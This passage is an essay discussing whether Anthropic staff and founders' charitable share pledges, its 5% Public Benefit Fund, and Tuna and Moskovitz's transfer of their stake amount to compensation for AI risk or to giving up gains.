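Employees choose which causes receive their shares. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. Some of it may first go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor give now and recommend recipients later. Employees also receive special voting shares, which thezvi says are almost entirely in proportion to their pledges. These votes cover only a few matters, but it would be strange if paying compensation gave someone more say over the company.

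The founders' pledge is charity rather than compensation. Someone who owes compensation can't choose which cause receives it, or revoke it. A man who owes his neighbour $15,000 for polluting her river still owes it after he gives $15,000 to a museum. The founders also haven't offered the money as payment for endangering people. Fortune connects their pledge with Dario Amodei's concern about inequality.

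The pledges do better as a way of giving up gains, if giving up gains only requires not keeping the money. Suppose the engineer is a newer employee and pledges half of her $600,000 in shares. Anthropic matches her pledge, so charities receive $600,000, but she has given up only $300,000 of her $900,000 gain. The other $300,000 comes from the company, and so from all its shareholders.

Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares for a new Public Benefit Fund. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* quotes the company as saying it might make "direct distributions to specific populations". Such payments would look more like compensation, though Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic's example was workers whose jobs AI might destabilise. The company has not said it will pay people for exposing them to catastrophic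 risk.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund Coefficient Giving, came closer to giving up their gains from Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. KSL reports that the couple transferred their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's value rises, so the causes it funds benefit from the company's success.
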